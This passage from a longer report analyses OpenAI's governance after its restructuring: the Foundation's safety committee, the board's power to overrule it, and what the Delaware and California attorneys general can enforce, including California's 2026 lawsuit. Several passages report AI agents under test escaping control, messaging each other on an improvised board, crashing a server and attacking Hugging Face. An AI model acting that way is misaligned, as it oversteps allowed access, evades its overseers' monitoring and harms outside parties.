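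The Foundation has a broader right under paragraph 13. OpenAI Group must sign a support agreement that gives the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The committee could therefore ask for engineers to repeat a suspicious test. If management refused, the committee would have to persuade the Foundation's board to insist. The support agreement is also unpublished.

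These rights help little if the committee has no reason to suspect a problem. Warning signs appeared months before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

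As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. Management may not have hidden anything, since the staff who first noticed the messages did not understand their significance. But five part-time members with no publicly known staff are unlikely to find such a problem unless someone brings it to them. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation. To do so, it would need people who can read the technical records and do not report to the managers under review.

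### Whether the Foundation's board could overrule the committee

The Foundation's board gave the committee its powers by resolution, and Delaware law ordinarily lets a board withdraw such powers the same way. The 2024 consent had to be unanimous because the board acted without a meeting, but a majority of the directors present at a meeting could normally change it by passing a new resolution, unless the Foundation's charter or bylaws require more.

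The memorandum makes it difficult to abolish the committee openly. Paragraph 11 requires that it "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and the Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. The board could apparently transfer the committee's work to a new committee with the same powers, because paragraph 8 refers to "any successor committee".

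Overruling the committee on one model might be easier. The memorandum does not make the committee's decisions final. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. OpenAI could argue that the full board has always had the final say and that overruling the committee does not change the committee's authority. An attorney general could reply that a committee cannot "require" a halt if other directors can cancel it. The 2024 consent may address this directly.

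The board could also change the committee's membership. Paragraph 10 restricts only who can be chair, so it does not prevent the Foundation from removing Christiano or adding several of the company's directors. The Foundation might not have to notify California in advance, because new members would not obviously change the committee's authority. Replacing Kolter as chair would be harder, because Christiano is the only other Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Any other successor would have to leave the company's board or join the Foundation's board from outside.

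If all five committee members voted to halt a model, the Foundation's six other directors could overrule them six to five, if a simple majority is enough. They would have to justify the release by the mission alone. Those six directors, Taylor, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince, all sit on OpenAI Group's board. Altman would be voting on whether to override a safety check on the company he runs. If he stood aside because of that conflict, the other five could at most tie the vote, and the halt would stand.

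## What the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce

Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. If the Foundation's board overruled a halt ordered by its own safety committee, the attorneys general could try to get a court to restore it, but an ordinary ChatGPT user could not.

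### Why two states have a say

A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or loosely defined to sue, so American law relies mainly on state attorneys general to hold directors to the charity's purpose. Delaware has this role because OpenAI's nonprofit incorporated there. Attorney General Jennings is elected by the voters of a state of about a million people. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

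California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. In paragraph 6 of its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in the state, so it would now have difficulty arguing that only Delaware may supervise the nonprofit.

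Both attorneys general exercise power over OpenAI Group mostly by enforcing the duties of the Foundation's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if those directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Either case would be hard to win because a judge would probably want evidence that the directors were disloyal or careless, not just wrong, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. Not For Private Gain expresses hope that the attorneys general will require the committee to record its reasons for each important decision, which would give them records to examine later.

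Neither attorney general has the same authority over Anthropic as over OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a public purpose, but its lawyers list only the company and long-standing stockholders as able to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general might claim a role if a court classed the Trust's purpose as charitable.

Consumer protection and criminal law apply to both companies. In August 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and attorneys general from across the country wrote to twelve AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about chatbots having sexual conversations with children, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. In September 2026, Bonta said his office was examining both companies over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety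 Failures*.

### Letters before the deal

Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024, after reports that it might become a for-profit company. She asked to review the terms before any deal closed, so that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Her office later hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

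Outside groups pressed Bonta to go further. In April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit and asked him to act. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* later urged both officials to reject even a plan that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

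The officials' sharpest letter came in early September 2025. A Californian couple had sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, and reports had linked ChatGPT to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers and then wrote to its board that the deaths were "unacceptable". They added that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). The letter also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

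If the attorneys general are right, an unsafe product can violate OpenAI's charitable purpose even when it breaks no consumer law. They did not have to test this claim in court, because OpenAI needed both of them to let the restructuring go ahead. In The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), Bonta said he would let OpenAI decide how to make ChatGPT safer but expected a response within days or weeks.

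OpenAI chair Bret Taylor later said that the company had made "several changes" after talking to the two offices, according to Fortune (2025). However, the officials obtained very little in writing about protecting teenagers. Paragraph 12 of the California memorandum commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, without naming any measure or setting a standard.

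Once the restructuring closed, Jennings and Bonta could no longer hold it up, so they now have to sue OpenAI or convince it that they will. Jennings told Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit" (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

### The two documents compared

Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed California's agreement for the state, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI, signed it for the nonprofit. In Delaware, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. Her department describes the commitments as conditions she secured before issuing it and does not mention a signature by OpenAI. If the statement is unilateral, as its title suggests, she might have to enforce it through her powers over charities, whereas Bonta can also sue for breach of an agreement. Not For Private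 Gain calls both documents memoranda of understanding and considers OpenAI bound by both.

The Delaware column below draws on the state's official summary and on Not For Private Gain's notes, which match the paragraphs of the two documents.

| Subject | Delaware statement | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation alone | The Foundation alone, while it holds OpenAI Class N stock |
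| Mission | The company's matches the nonprofit's, which stays in place "after the recapitalization" | The company's matches the nonprofit's, which stays the same "as of the Recapitalization" |
| SSC | Stays at the Foundation, with approval rights and the power to halt releases | The same, with advance notice to the state of material changes to its authority |
| Directors on the Foundation's board only | Two within a year, including the SSC's chair | The SSC's chair and, within a year, at least one other "current" director |
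| Notice of changes to control | 21 days | 21 days |
| Meetings with the state | Foundation directors twice a year, company executives quarterly | The same |
| Location | Apparently no commitment | Both headquarters in California, with exceptions |
| Duration | Not given in the official summary | Until both parties agree in writing to end it |
| Forum for disputes | Not given in the official summary | San Francisco Superior Court |

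The entry on location is inferred from Not For Private Gain, which matches Delaware's first paragraph to California's second. Delaware therefore probably left out California's first paragraph, which covers the headquarters. The headquarters commitment is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the Foundation's ability to advance its mission, so if the board concluded that the mission required a move to Texas, California might get only 21 days' notice.

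The wording on the mission could matter more, because "as of the Recapitalization" may mean only that the restructuring itself did not change the nonprofit's mission. Paragraph 19 requires notice before the Foundation consents to a change in OpenAI Group's mission, but it does not mention changes to the Foundation's own mission. Since the two missions must match, though, the Foundation could not change its own much without also changing the company's, which would require notice.

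Delaware Public Media reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the safety committee. According to the official summary, however, only one of the two directors who sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's has to be on the committee, as its chair.

California's agreement is with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group is not named as a party. Yet only OpenAI Group can carry out several of the commitments, such as publishing a yearly report on progress toward the mission. If OpenAI Group failed to publish the report, California would presumably sue the Foundation for not making it comply. The Foundation could not easily argue that it had no power to do so, since it appoints the company's directors.

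The memorandum sets no fine for breaking a commitment, so a judge would have to choose the remedy, most likely an order to comply. The memorandum has no expiry date, but a later attorney general could agree to end it or choose not to enforce it.

### The conditions on California's promise

Bonta did not approve the restructuring in the memorandum. He agreed not to object to it, in reliance on what OpenAI had told him. Paragraph 22 makes that promise depend on three conditions:

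- No material change to OpenAI's business, condition or operations makes the information it provided out of date.
- OpenAI has left out no facts material to the state's review.
- The nonprofit's board approves the restructuring.

The third condition was easy to meet. The first is vague because it has no end date. If it still applied, OpenAI would have broken it many times, because its business has changed a great deal since October 2025. It more plausibly covers the short period between the review and the closing, which took place the day after the memorandum was dated.

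The second condition could matter for years. Suppose investigators found in 2028 that OpenAI had withheld an internal estimate valuing the nonprofit's old rights at three times what it received for them. Bonta's successor could argue that the promise not to object never took effect. A judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring, because thousands of employees and investors have relied on it. An order to give the Foundation more stock or more independent directors seems more likely.

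In paragraph 28, the attorney general also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". California can therefore sue OpenAI under its other laws, and sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties, even if OpenAI keeps every commitment in the memorandum.

### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

Suppose OpenAI Group wants to list its shares and let public stockholders elect its directors. It offers the Foundation $60 billion for charitable work if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock, and the Foundation's board favors the deal.

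The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, but because the board would be consenting to a change of control, paragraph 19 requires it to give California at least 21 days' written notice first. If the Foundation sent the notice at 5:30 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, the period would start on Monday 8 March, because notices that arrive after 5 p.m. count from the next business day. The Foundation could then consent on 29 March.

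The notice must contain all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. California's lawyers find that the Foundation left out a valuation of the rights it would lose. The Foundation supplies it at noon on Thursday 15 April, which moves the earliest date to 6 May. Paragraph 20 also lets the state hire experts to check the valuation and bill the Foundation for the experts' reasonable costs.

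The Foundation can consent on 6 May even if the attorney general objects, because neither paragraph 19 nor paragraph 20 requires the state's approval. To stop the deal, the attorney general would have to ask a judge in the San Francisco Superior Court to block it. The attorney general might argue that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board and put the company first. The directors would reply that $60 billion could cure diseases, and the judge might side with either.

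Under the memorandum, the deal goes ahead if California does nothing. If the state had a consent right, the deal could not proceed until the Foundation persuaded the state to approve it. California law gives the attorney general this stronger power over some charities. For example, a nonprofit that wants to sell a hospital generally needs the attorney general's written consent.

The notice period still prevents the Foundation from giving up control overnight, and the prospect of a lawsuit may deter investors. Delaware would also get notice and could sue separately. But if nobody stopped the deal, the Foundation would lose its appointment power and consent rights along with the stock. The memorandum does not tie the safety committee's powers to the stock, so on paper the committee could still halt the company's models even after the Foundation could no longer choose its directors.

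### California's lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack

Bonta's most forceful action against OpenAI so far has relied mainly on laws that apply to any business. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He served a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

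The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

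The suit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

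Neither claim alleges a breach of the memorandum or of charity law, though Bonta's powers under them may still be useful. General business law was probably easier to use because it lets him target the company's conduct directly, without having to prove that the Foundation's directors were disloyal or careless. It also lets him ask a judge to control how OpenAI tests models. The memorandum may not help much with testing, since the committee's express power to halt covers releases.

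One allegation in the complaint bears on paragraph 18 of the memorandum, which commits OpenAI to giving the state "timely information about its operations" ahead of their regular meetings. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the promised meetings have not given California the information it wanted about the risks of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

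The fines may not deter OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. A judge could instead count each misled customer as a separate violation, which would make the penalty much larger. Any penalty against the Foundation would also come from the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

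California also has economic reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Several of the memorandum's opening clauses concern jobs and tax revenue. These interests might make the state lenient toward OpenAI, but the lawsuit is good evidence that Bonta has not been.

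States with no authority over the Foundation have also taken OpenAI to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepted third-party oversight and other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users before California filed its case. Jennings does not appear to have publicly used her powers over the nonprofit in response to the 2026 incidents.

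### Whether anyone else can enforce the purpose

A charity's directors can usually sue to enforce its purpose, and donors sometimes can if they attached conditions to their gifts. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued over its move toward profit and lost.

Musk's defeat does not by itself settle whether another donor could sue, because a case can fail for reasons other than the plaintiff's right to bring it, such as weak facts or a late filing. Witnesses were testifying in May 2026, so at least some of Musk's claims had survived the early stage at which judges often dismiss plaintiffs with no right to sue. But a donor has to prove a personal right to sue, which the attorneys general do not need. Musk also ran a competitor, which made it easy to question his motives.

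In early 2025, California Attorney General Bonta asked a federal judge to dismiss him from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court, protected him and that Musk had stated no valid claim against him. Private plaintiffs usually cannot make an attorney general sue, though they may be able to embarrass one who does not act.

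For most people, then, the practical option is to write to the attorney general. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to check whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect it well enough from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. OpenAI also wrote to Bonta in April 2026 to complain about Musk, and his office said it was reviewing the letter, ArcaMax reported.

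### What the officials won and missed

California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions he won from OpenAI ensured that the company would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stay in California (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Jennings said the concessions she won would keep the nonprofit's "public safety mission" first throughout the OpenAI enterprise.

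Not For Private Gain credits the officials with winning 20 concessions and says the December 2024 plan would have left them almost no oversight of the business. It still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It especially praises the mission-only rule on safety matters, but says the rule does not clearly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission conflict, such as lobbying. Jennings's description is therefore too broad.

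The critics also regret that the nonprofit lost its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a change that neither attorney general's announcement mentions. OpenAI used to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern and exclude it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit could have decided not to sell such a system at all. Microsoft's rights now run to 2032 and include AGI, according to Fortune. The Foundation can still object to a release on safety grounds, but it no longer has a separate right to keep AGI off the market for other reasons, such as the concentration of wealth.

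The two sides agree about the value of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is separate from the charter filed with Delaware. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the "key concessions". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group only to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the company will use. The memorandum refers to the copy on OpenAI's website instead of attaching one, which could cause a dispute if OpenAI edited the page.

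The critics say that the attorneys general now supervise a nonprofit that controls less of the business, but that they have gained regular meetings and specific commitments to check. It is easier to prove that OpenAI failed to publish a report than that its directors were disloyal.

The disagreement about money is harder to judge. The nonprofit's stake rose from a reported 2% of the old for-profit to 26% of the new company, but the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. If OpenAI became as profitable as its founders once imagined, that right could have been worth far more than the stake. In the memorandum, California relied on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Delaware hired Moelis to analyze the deal, but its announcement does not give the firm's valuation.

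EyesOnOpenAI wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares. A listing would put a market price on the Foundation's stake, but not on the above-cap profits it gave up.
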